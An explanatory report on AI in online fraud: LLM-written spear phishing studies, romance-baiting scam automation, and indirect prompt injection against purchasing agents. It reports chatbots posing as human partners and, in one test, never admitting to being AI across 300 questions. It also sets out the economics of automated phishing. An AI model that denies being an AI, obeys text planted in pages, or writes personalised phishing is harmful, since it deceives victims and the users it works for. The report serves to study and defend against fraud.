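# AI agents in phishing, scams and fraudulent purchases

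## Phishing, scams and the AI agents involved

Online fraud uses deception over the internet to take money or information from people. Criminals use language models to write to victims and talk with them. Language models are AI systems trained to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Criminals can also deceive the AI agents that people have begun to use to shop and pay on their behalf. These agents are language models that use tools, such as a browser or a wallet, to carry out a task in several steps.

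### Phishing, scams and payment fraud

Phishing is the sending of messages that appear to come from a trusted sender, to get someone to click a link, log in, pay or reveal information. The classic case is an email that looks like it came from a bank and links to a copy of the bank's login page. Spear phishing is tailored to one recipient using facts about them, such as their employer or a colleague's name. "Scam" is a broader term for any scheme that deceives someone out of money or personal information, and a scam may run for months without a suspicious link.

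Payment fraud can be authorised or unauthorised. In authorised fraud, the criminal tricks the victim into making the payment, for example by transferring money to a false investment or buying from a shop that does not exist. In unauthorised fraud, the criminal pays with a stolen card number or login, without the victim's approval. Phishing can lead to either. The difference matters because a bank that watches for strangers using an account will not notice a payment made by the real owner, and because refund rules generally give more protection to people who never approved the payment.

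Purchases made through a purchasing agent, meaning an AI agent that searches for, chooses or pays for goods on a user's behalf, can be hard to classify under this distinction. If a user told an agent to buy a kettle and a dishonest web page led it to buy something else, the user authorised a purchase but not the one the agent made.

### Phishing volume and fraud losses

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association whose members include banks, online retailers and law enforcement bodies, regularly publishes counts of phishing attacks. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists 1,069,681 attacks for April to June 2026, up 10.1% from the first quarter. June had 425,808, the most in any month since April 2023. The annual total changed little between 2024 and 2025, from 3.76 million to 3.8 million (APWG, 2026), and the latest quarter was below the second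 quarter of 2025, which had 1,130,393 attacks.

In these figures, APWG counts each phishing website as one "attack", however many links, messages or victims it involves. If a gang used a language model to write a thousand different emails that all led to one fake login page, they would still count as one attack. APWG's count of distinct email subject lines should be more sensitive to that kind of change. It more than doubled from 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026 to 83,951 in the second. But that swing can't reliably be attributed to AI, because the count had been 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 before it fell, and APWG warns that some email systems now stop users from forwarding phishing messages to it.

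The best-known American source for money lost is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects complaints from the public. Reported losses rose 26% to $20.877 billion in 2025, including $17.7 billion from fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The number of complaints rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

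Phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) drew 191,561 complaints, more than any other category. Yet phishing is not among IC3's ten costliest crimes, probably because it is often only the first step and victims report the loss under whatever came next. Investment fraud tops the list at $8.6 billion from 72,984 complaints, or roughly $118,000 each. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get an employee to send money, is second at $3 billion. In both, the victim usually makes the payment. Credit card and check fraud, much of it unauthorised, is tenth at $282 million, though people who find a strange charge on a card tend to call their bank rather than the FBI.

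None of these totals isolates the part that AI played, and APWG does not try to. The FBI's report on 2025 was its first with a section on AI-related scams. *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (Security Boulevard, 2026) gives the FBI's count as 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The count is hard to interpret. It misses some cases because victims usually cannot tell whether a model wrote the message that fooled them, but it may also include fake investments that merely advertise AI trading.

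### The fraudster's tool and the fraudster's target

When a fraudster uses AI as a tool, the victim is a person and the fraud is mostly an old one. A language model drafts the phishing email, translates it, gathers facts about the recipient or keeps up the conversation. AI mainly changes how much each attempt costs the criminal, and perhaps how convincing it is.

When AI is the target of fraud, a criminal tries to mislead a purchasing agent, and the person who sent the agent may never see the page that misled it. Some of this resembles fraud against people, since a fake shop can deceive an agent much as it deceives a human customer. But a criminal can also write text that gives the agent orders, which has no close equivalent in fraud against people. AI can be both tool and target in the same fraud, since a criminal may well use a model to write the fake shop where someone else's agent spends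 money.

### What makes a language model an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it can recommend a kettle but not buy one. Developers turn it into an agent by adding tools, memory and a loop that runs the model repeatedly.

Tools are programs that the model can call to open a web page, fill in a form, send an email or charge a card. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Memory is text that the software saves, such as the user's address or notes on what the agent has done so far, and feeds back to the model later. In each round of the loop, the model reads everything so far and writes the next step, then the software performs that step and adds the result. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished, and one purchase may take many rounds.

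How much an agent may do without asking varies a great deal. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that handle money, distinguish four levels:

- Level 0: the agent only gives advice, and people take all the actions.
- Level 1: the agent carries out types of transaction that a person has approved in advance, within strict limits, and a person decides on exceptions.
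- Level 2: the agent makes a broad range of transactions under a policy, and people review them from time to time.
- Level 3: people set goals and constraints, and nobody oversees single transactions.

Mao and colleagues reserve the term "autonomous financial agent" for a system that holds money or payment credentials and spends without human approval of each transaction. ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature that OpenAI launched in November 2026, does not meet that definition because the user confirms every purchase. Mao and colleagues also point out that researchers have long studied software that pays on a person's behalf. The new part is a payer that reasons open-endedly, relies on unvetted tools, and takes in ordinary language that an attacker can write.

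### One purchase, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent for an electric kettle under $60 that will arrive by Friday, and that everyone involved is honest.

| Step | What the agent does | Whose text it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Takes in the task and its limits | The user's, along with the developer's standing instructions and any saved memory |
| Search | Sends a query and receives a list of products | Sellers' and advertisers', in the order the search service chose |
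| Reading pages | Opens several product pages and compares them | Sellers' descriptions, strangers' reviews, advertisements, and page code that a human visitor never sees |
| Choice | Weighs price, delivery date and ratings | Its own notes, with the text from earlier steps often still in the input |
| Cart | Adds the kettle, enters the address, picks a delivery option | The shop's checkout page, including any offers of extras |
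| Payment | Asks for approval and pays | The user's approval, then the shop's confirmation |

The user makes the request and gives the approval. For most of the steps in between, the agent works from text written by sellers or unidentified reviewers, even when it never opens a shop's website. For example, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how merchants submit product feeds and promotions so that their catalogues appear directly in ChatGPT.

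Products differ most at the payment step. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a wallet in which the user stores a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real details. Each approval also leaves a record of what the user allowed. Some payment protocols go further and use mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what the user requested, what went into the cart and what the agent paid. These measures protect the card number well but do less to protect the choice of product, because the user reviews the items and the total without seeing the pages that led the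 agent to them.

### Why a model can take data for instructions

When the agent chooses a kettle, the model's input is one long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, the search results and the contents of several web pages. The software usually puts markers between these parts, and developers train models to give the user's words priority over a web page's. But the model processes all the text in the same way, and the priority is a learned tendency rather than a guarantee. Conventional software can keep instructions and data separate. For example, a program can send a database its command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so that the name can't run as a command. A language model has no such second channel. If a product review contains an order addressed to whatever assistant is reading it, only the model's training can keep the agent from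 obeying, and training sometimes fails. Text planted in material an agent reads, such as a page, review or email, that the agent treats as an instruction is called indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the agent and only leaves text where the agent will find it, as attackers have already done on live websites. Developers can't simply train models to ignore every instruction on a page, because a useful agent has to follow a shop's directions for entering a discount code or choosing a delivery slot.

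### How far purchasing agents are in use

Purchasing agents existed as products by late 2026, but most of those companies had announced were pilots or limited launches. Mastercard's chief executive told analysts in October 2025 that the first agent transaction had gone through the company's network that quarter. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that U.S. Bank and Citibank cardholders could already use Mastercard's Agent Pay system and that other American banks were due to follow in November.

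Several companies have claimed European firsts for payments made by AI agents. Payment Expert's *Mastercard and Santander bring agentic payments into regulated banking* (2026) covered one in March 2026, a live payment by an agent on Santander's own infrastructure. Rolfe noted in *Santander and Mastercard in Europe’s first live agentic payment* that it was a pilot, not a commercial rollout. In June The Paypers reported another from the payment processor Worldline, the bank ING and Mastercard, in which a customer looking for an anniversary gift got concert tickets within a set budget. The agent belonged to the merchant, so it was not searching the wider web. Mastercard's own claim for that payment was narrower, that every part of the transaction took place in Europe.

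That narrower claim comes from *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce* (van de Walle, 2026). Van de Walle, a Mastercard executive, wrote that the network now supported Agent Pay for all its European card issuers, and listed 36 banks and card companies that had completed live transactions. These "controlled" transactions involved real cards and banks, but the agent made them on Mastercard's own site, Priceless.com, so it did not have to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar shop.

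Visa runs a comparable European programme called Agentic Ready. More than 40 banks were using it by November 2026, according to medianet's *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026). Visa opened it to merchants and payment companies that month, and over 85 of them joined. Cyprus Mail's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale trusted AI commerce across Europe* (2026) describes the aim as helping them "prepare for agent-initiated transactions", and Europe is broadly still at that stage.

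OpenAI has launched a checkout, pulled back and launched again. In September 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout, which let American users buy from Etsy sellers inside a chat. In March 2026 OpenAI said the first version had not been flexible enough, and that merchants could use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. TechRound reported that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not complete purchases there, and that few merchants were using the feature. TechInformed found that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners.

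ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November. It is open at first only to American subscribers to the Pro plan, a small part of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Constantin reported that OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time period. That would move the product to something like Level 2.

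Retailers are split on whether to let AI agents buy from them, and shoppers are pressing them to allow it, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets. Amazon keeps other companies' agents from buying on its site, but brought its own version of agentic shopping to Canada the same month, as MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026) reported. Even a shop that accepts agents may block one by accident, because fraud systems can flag an agent's legitimate purchase as fraud.

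Outside the card networks, some agents already pay one another in cryptocurrency. Mao and colleagues cite more than $3 million in such transactions on one platform, Virtuals, without escrow or any check that the seller delivered. Nobody has audited that figure, but it does measure spending. The card companies and OpenAI have announced numbers of banks, partners and users, but not of purchases, so outsiders cannot work out how often an agent pays a shop it has never dealt with before. Such payments are probably still rare, which limits what criminals can earn from deceiving agents for now.

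## Phishing emails written and personalised by language models

Before language models, phishers had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the message to each one. They could send one vague email to a million addresses at almost no cost, but nearly everyone would ignore it. Tailored emails worked far better. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites an older experiment in which information from the target's social network raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. But a person had to research and write each tailored email, so spear phishing made sense mainly against valuable targets, such as someone who could approve a large bank transfer.

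Researchers have automated personalised phishing in three stages. First, software searches the web for the target and saves the text of the pages it finds. A language model then discards page menus and text about other people with the same name, and writes a profile of the target's job, interests and affiliations. Finally, a model uses the profile to write an email that appears to come from someone the target could plausibly hear from. Each extra recipient takes a little computing time and almost none of the criminal's attention, so one campaign can be both large and personal.

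### A field test on 7,741 university employees

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested spear phishing by language models on 7,741 employees of a German university, TU Braunschweig. The researchers found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 employees. Language models researched and wrote a spear phishing email to each of 3,310 of these people, starting from only the address. For another 100, chosen at random, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing did the same by hand, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write.

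Everyone else got one of two generic emails. One was a password-reset notice that the researchers had adapted from the university's earlier training exercises. GPT-4o wrote the other, an invitation to a staff survey.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks per email sent | Clicks per email delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing, model | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing, human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
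| Generic, model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues publish click rates of 10.0%, 24.2%, 3.7% and 4.1%. The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the others are shares of emails delivered, so it slightly understates the model's result. Delivered emails are the better basis because many of the addresses without public information were dead.

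A week before the first phishing email, the university told staff about the exercise and sent them links to training material, but did not give the dates. This warning probably lowered all four rates, since Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more when they had no warning. The university also exempted the test emails from its spam filter, so the rates do not account for filtering. Filtering may have made very little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers exposed it to them.

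The human writer did much better than the models, at 24% against 10%, even though both worked from the same kind of public information. One specialist wrote all the human emails, and only 99 were delivered, so the true human rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above 10%. The gap is partly due to the models being weak. Czybik and colleagues used small, openly available models that run on a single graphics card because they assumed a criminal would not want an AI company to see the work. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles. The gap is therefore a rough measure of how much more a better model could get out of the same public facts.

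### How much of the gain comes from personalisation

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost triples the click rate. Counting only delivered emails, the click rate was 10.4% for spear phishing, about 2.6 times the 3.9% for the two generic emails combined. But the spear phishing went only to people who had public information available about them, and most of the generic emails went to people who had none, so the gap may simply reflect differences in how the two groups use email.

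The researchers had allowed for this by sending generic emails to 600 people with public information about them. These people clicked on 5.9% of the emails delivered to them, compared with 3.6% among people without public information. The click rate for personalised emails was about 1.8 times this fairer baseline of 5.9%. The comparison group produced only 32 clicks, so the true ratio could be as low as 1.2 or as high as 2.5.

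Even this ratio reflects both personalisation and subject matter. The spear phishing emails were mostly conference invitations, offers of collaboration and similar university business, while the generic emails were about a password and a survey. Some of the extra clicks may have come from people who would have opened any conference invitation, even one that didn't mention their research.

The results also varied with how much information the models had about each person. Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three roughly equal groups by the length of the profile the model wrote about them. The rates below are shares of delivered emails, with the two generic emails combined.

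| Length of profile | Model-written spear phishing | Generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

People with the longest profiles clicked on spear phishing emails about half as often as the others. For them, personalisation added almost nothing to the click rate of a generic email. They clicked on generic emails about as often as people with the shortest profiles did, which gives little support to the idea that people with a large public presence, such as professors, are warier of email in general. However, each figure for generic emails is based on only 10 to 12 clicks.

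Collecting more data about someone did not make these attacks work better. Czybik and colleagues think this is because longer profiles led to worse emails. The model repeated the few facts in a short profile and stayed close to them, but it paraphrased more and drifted off the subject when the profile was long. They base this on the words that profiles and emails shared, which is weak evidence because a short email will always use a smaller share of a longer profile. The typical difference was also tiny, with 17% of the profile's words reappearing in the email for the longest profiles and 18% for the others. Another possibility is that well-known academics get so many dubious conference invitations that they ignore them.

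### Why 54% and 10% can both be right

A smaller experiment produced much higher rates. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), recruited 101 volunteers around university campuses, mostly with the offer of a $5 gift card. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, asked for their university and field, and assigned them at random to four groups:

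- The control group received a spam email that the researchers had reworked until email programs accepted it, and 12% clicked.
- The second group received an email by human experts in phishing, and 54% clicked.
- The third received emails that an automated tool had researched with GPT-4o and written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 54% clicked.
- The fourth received emails from the same tool after a person had checked and sometimes edited them, and 56% clicked.

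The tool found accurate and sufficient information in 88% of cases and profiled the wrong person in 4%. The human checks took under three minutes per email and made no detectable difference.

Much of the gap between the 54% and 10% click rates for personalised emails comes from who received them and what they had been told. Heiding and colleagues sent offers of research work to volunteers, many of them students, who had agreed to receive emails matched to their interests. Czybik and colleagues wrote to employees whose university had just told them to delete anything suspicious. Generic emails drew clicks from 12% of the volunteers and about 4% of the employees, so the volunteers were around three times as likely to click. That difference accounts for roughly more than half of the fivefold gap between the personalised emails, though the 12% is based on only three clicks.

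Heiding and colleagues also used two of the strongest models of 2024, and their volunteers had supplied the facts needed to find the right person online. The other team used much smaller models and started with only email addresses. All of these models are now old, and neither 54% nor 10% measures how often people would click on an email from a current one. For an ordinary workplace, a rate nearer 10% is the better starting point, because employees don't sign up for the emails first. The volunteers' rate could also have been higher. In the 2024 preprint of their study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues note that only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed the gift card within a week, so some may never have checked their email.

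### Do models beat human phishers?

In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, automated AI phishing emails and emails written by human experts both had a click rate of 54%. The automated emails drew 4.5 times as many clicks as the control, a reworked spam email, which the preprint expresses as "350% better than the control group". The experiment does not show that AI phishing is about four times as effective as human phishing, a common claim that may come from this comparison with the control.

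The experiment also does not establish that models and experts are equally effective. Each group had about 25 people, and 14 clicks from 26 people are compatible with a true click rate from 35% to 71%. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting mistake made the link extend over the last 25 words of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The numbers are too small to tell whether the mistake increased clicks, but if it did, the experts' 54% click rate is too high.

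The experts wrote a single email offering interdisciplinary research posts to everyone in their group, while the tool wrote a separate email for each person. The experts' email, aimed at students in general, did as well as the emails about each student's own work. This suggests that choosing a subject the whole group cares about can matter as much as knowing facts about each member. Choosing such a subject requires neither a web search nor a language model. Heiding and colleagues expect such an email to fail with a more varied audience, which seems right, but they did not test it.

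In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, a human expert who wrote to each person separately outperformed small language models by a factor of 2.3. Because the models were small, this result doesn't settle what the best models could do.

In a 2025 study involving 9,129 people at a university, Bethany and colleagues compared language models with human writers in lateral phishing, where a criminal who has taken over one account in an organisation emails other people inside it. The emails come from a real colleague's address, so recipients are more likely to trust them than emails from a stranger. Czybik and colleagues report that the model-written emails could match the human-written ones, but note that they were not tailored to individual recipients. The result therefore applies to messages written for a whole organisation, and doesn't show whether automated research about each person makes phishing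 more effective.

### Which details persuade and which arouse suspicion

Some personalised emails get clicks, but click rates don't show which details made them effective. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 180 American workers. Each worker supplied their name, employer, job title, responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each worker, two at each of four levels of detail. The workers, who knew the emails were simulated, rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

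| Facts available to the model | Average rating (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The effect of personalisation is modest. The model achieved most of it knowing only the target's employer, and only the emails that included a coworker and project made recipients clearly more willing to open the link than emails based on the employer alone.

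How an email used the coworker's name seems to have mattered a great deal. At the highest level of detail, 300 emails came from a named person other than the coworker and mentioned the coworker. Workers said they would open the link in 47.3% of them. Another 58 emails at the same level came from a department, or from a named person who did not mention the coworker. By subtraction, workers said they would open the link in only about 21% of those, a lower rate than for emails written with no detail except the employer. The model chose the senders and the researchers sorted them afterwards, so other differences between the emails may explain part of this gap.

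The workers' written explanations are consistent with this. Of their 329 comments on personal details, two thirds called the details convincing. Most of the rest were about details that were wrong or vague, such as a request for lesson plans sent to someone who does not write any. Of 62 comments on the use of email, 58 were negative, often because a real request of that kind would have come by phone or office chat. Requests for passwords or documents also put people off. Offers of a gift or a favour mostly helped, and opinion on urgency was almost evenly split, even though many people know it as a warning sign.

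This helps explain the disappointing results for long profiles at TU Braunschweig. The American workers entered the facts themselves, so the facts were correct and current. They also included a shared project with a named coworker, which a web search often won't find. More detail helped when it was true and relevant to the recipient's working life, which scraped web text may not be.

Criminals may find some of the information that staff pages lack on social media. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had five models, all now outdated, write nearly 18,000 phishing emails based on public posts from 200 Instagram accounts. They did not send any of the emails. They estimate that 10 to 15 posts per person are enough, because further posts add little new information. But a typical email contained only one or two facts about its target, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the models made up most of the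 other names and places.

Those few facts seem to have been enough to make a difference. Seventy people recruited online each judged three phishing emails and two genuine ones. Half saw the model-written phishing, which they rated 2.75 out of 5 for suspicion on average. The other half saw real spear phishing from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's collection of reported attacks, which they rated 4.44. The first group found the model-written emails slightly less suspicious than the genuine ones. Model-written emails that seemed more personal and had a more credible sender aroused less suspicion. Those with threats about a compromised account, romantic approaches or offers of something in exchange for information aroused the most.

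The comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are. The real phishing emails had all been recognised and reported, so the most convincing real attacks may be missing. The genuine emails were old business messages from the energy company Enron, which could well look odd to a stranger today. The raters were not the targets, so they could tell that an email looked personal but not that it congratulated someone on the wrong birthday, the kind of error that made the American workers suspicious.

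A more general weakness of ratings is that people asked to judge an email read it carefully. Someone clearing an inbox between meetings may miss both flattering details and incorrect ones. Francia and colleagues call their measure an intention to click, and their 43% is not a forecast for a real office.

Among workers in their survey who would not have opened the link, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would have just deleted it rose from 14% to 20%. An organisation that gets a report can warn everyone else and block the sender. If personalised emails do lead to fewer reports, they could do more damage than a comparison of click rates suggests.

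### From the price of a click to profit

The models' clearest advantage is cost. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on searches and computing to produce 4,010 emails, or $0.03 each. One recipient in ten clicked, so each click cost about $0.30. The human writer spent 7 minutes on each of 100 emails and got 24 clicks, or one click per 29 minutes of skilled labour. That labour costs about $17 at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, and about $1.10 at the $2.25 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use as a world average. Even the lower figure is more than three times the model's cost per click.

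A criminal with a limited number of targets may still do better with hand-written emails, even though each click takes more work. If hand-written emails had kept their click rate across all 3,310 people who got model-written spear phishing, they would have brought in about 800 clicks instead of 330. They would also have taken about 386 hours to write, or 49 minutes for each additional click. That would be a poor use of time in most frauds, but could be worthwhile against the finance department of a large company.

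Clicks are also worth nothing in themselves. Heiding and colleagues write a phisher's expected revenue from one email as

revenue = *m* × *p* × *q*

where *p* is the chance that the recipient clicks, *q* is the chance that a click leads to money, and *m* is the amount gained when it does. They set *m* at $136, from industry estimates. They found no credible figure for *q*, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate online marketing: 0.6% in the worst industry, 2.35% in the middle and 7.9% in the best. With a click rate of 54% and the middle value of *q*, an automated email earns about $1.72. With the 10% from TU Braunschweig, it earns $0.32.

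They conclude from this model that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. The comparison disadvantages the human experts by counting 30 minutes of their work for every recipient, although in the experiment they wrote one email for the whole group. At American wages and the middle value of *q*, the experts then lose $31 an hour, while the automated tool makes $66. Counting the half-hour once for all 24 recipients would turn the experts' loss into a profit of about $48 an hour. The automated tool would still make more, but its advantage is large only when the targets are too varied to share an email.

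The number of targets needed for automation to pay off also depends heavily on the click rate. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of building their tool at $16,120, based on 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour. At world-average wages and the middle value of *q*, they calculate that a criminal would recover this after about 9,900 targets. With a 10% click rate, the same formula gives roughly 70,000 targets, and at the lowest value of *q* the campaign never breaks even. A criminal who buys a ready-made phishing kit avoids most of the building cost, so many gangs would probably break even with fewer targets than these figures suggest.

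The least certain number is *q*. Both experiments stopped at the click, which took people to a page of safety advice in one and a survey in the other. Some people who click will notice a strange login page and leave, and others will type in a password that is useless to the criminal without a second login step. But people who have believed a personalised email might be more willing than usual to go on, in which case marketing figures would be too low. The $136 is an average that covers everything from worthless passwords to the occasional company that transfers millions, so a campaign that loses money on nearly every email can still make a profit if it reaches one such company.

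## Scams carried on through long conversations

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal builds affection or friendship with someone over weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. A phishing email, by contrast, succeeds or fails in the few seconds before someone clicks or deletes it. Romance-baiting is commonly called "pig butchering", a term some researchers avoid because it dehumanises the victims.

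*‘Fake love’ crypto scammers ensnare US victims* (Chopra and Goldhamer) describes a technology worker in Philadelphia who lost $450,000 to a supposed wine trader after months of online courtship. ICIJ (2026), a consortium of investigative journalists, cites American government data for 2025 showing over 70,000 reports of romance scams and $1.47 billion in losses, or about $21,000 per report. That total probably misses many romance-baiting cases, because victims may report them as investment fraud.

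### The three stages and who does the work

Much of what researchers know about these operations from the inside comes from Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims between 2022 and 2025, focusing on scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where crime syndicates house and control their workers. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

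| Stage | What the scammers do | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact ("Hook") | Send opening messages in bulk, such as texts to a "wrong number", and find out who has money and seems receptive | Low-level workers |
| Trust-building ("Line") | Chat every day for weeks or months as an attractive, successful person who gradually brings up investing | Low-level workers |
| Extraction ("Sinker") | Bring the victim onto a fake trading platform, show early profits, press for larger sums, then invent fees when the victim tries to withdraw | Senior staff |

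Workers in the first stage collect a target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep voicing doubts. Victims who reach the last stage can often withdraw some real money at first, which makes the platform look genuine.

Gressel and colleagues mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. About 260 of them (87%) contacted victims and built trust, while the other 40 or so handled money extraction, technology, money laundering and management. The 87% share could be quite different elsewhere. The handover to senior staff is better established, because insiders described it consistently across all 145 interviews.

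The Associated Press obtained records from one of these workers, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers had taken to a compound in Myanmar. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports that he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and worked under supervisors who carried electric batons. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift and had four days to make each of them fall in love. His records show about 50,000 targets in one month, far more than he could have got to know at that rate, so most probably received little more than an opening message.

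The first two stages suit automation well. The work is almost entirely text, and workers follow playbooks. One survivor described copying and pasting from prepared dialogues, and Koorimannil told the AP, "Everyone is a robot there." Because a different person takes over for extraction, a syndicate could replace the earlier workers with software and leave the last stage unchanged. Extraction is harder to automate because it requires improvising when a victim resists, and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation.

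Automation could also change who gets targeted. Scammers drop doubtful or slow-replying people early because continuing to talk to them takes a worker's time. If automated conversations take almost no worker time, scammers have less reason to give up on anyone.

### How much the compounds had automated by 2025

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews. All 34 insiders interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, translated their chats, or had the model rewrite a rough draft in the style of, for example, an upper-class professional. The researchers found the interviewees through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, so the result does not show that every compound used ChatGPT, but it is very unlikely that only a few enthusiasts used it occasionally.

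Fewer than 35% of the interviewees reported other uses, which were still at the pilot stage. Some teams used models to vary their opening messages, and some tested whether one worker could use a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a scam in which AI handled the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message.

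Specialist companies supplied some of the software. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by C4ADS, a research group that worked with the AP, describes little-known companies that built ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into tools for scam compounds. These tools let scammers work in dozens of languages and let bosses monitor the scammers, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *How US tech is being used globally to scam Americans of billions*. Koorimannil used such software, which helps explain how one person could court people in at least 17 countries.

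The interviews are now more than a year old, and scams have become more automated since. iMagazine's *Przerażająca ewolucja oszustw randkowych* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic described dating scams in which AI ran the conversations and people stepped in briefly to make them seem authentic.

### A week of chatting with an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could win the kind of trust these scams exploit. They recruited volunteers, mostly through a university, for what they called a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person. The volunteers did not know that the other was an AI agent, which wrote its messages with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and kept summaries of earlier days so it could refer back to them.

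Both partners followed a seven-day plan that the researchers adapted from scam playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform.

Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. The AI partner got about ten of them (46%) to install its app, and the human partner got about four (18%). Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no test result. Since every volunteer had both partners, whether the difference is significant depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If even one of them did not, it would arise at least 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

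The result on trust is firmer. Volunteers rated both partners in questionnaires and trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap about 7 times in 1,000). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust, which includes being able to confide in someone. Its lead on reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep a promise, was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

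The AI's attentiveness may explain much of its advantage. The volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI partner, and several praised it as a good listener. One called the conversations "almost addictive". The human partners were university staff who did this as part of their normal work, with six hours of training. Real scammers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their targets, so they may well be more persuasive. But an AI agent can give each person close attention, which someone like Koorimannil can't do with more than 100 people to answer in a shift.

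The app requests also differed: the human partner recommended a puzzle app, while the AI partner recommended a productivity app, having mentioned two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve the app. A request with a personal story behind it is harder to turn down, so the pretext may explain some of the gap between ten and four.

Neither percentage is a forecast of how many people would hand over money. The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, and installing an app for a university study is a much smaller step than investing savings. The volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, so the experiment did not test the contact stage, when most targets presumably never reply. The short duration matters less than it seems, since Koorimannil's bosses allowed him only four days.

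Some volunteers briefly suspected the AI partner, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When the researchers revealed at the end that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Another likely reason is that the volunteers could now compare two partners, knowing that exactly one was a machine, whereas a scam victim has no such comparison to make.

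Asking the partner directly whether it was an AI would not have helped. In a separate test, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 play the same role and asked each model five questions such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times per question. None of the 300 answers disclosed that it came from an AI. All three models are now old, so current ones may answer differently.

### Why content filters missed the scam

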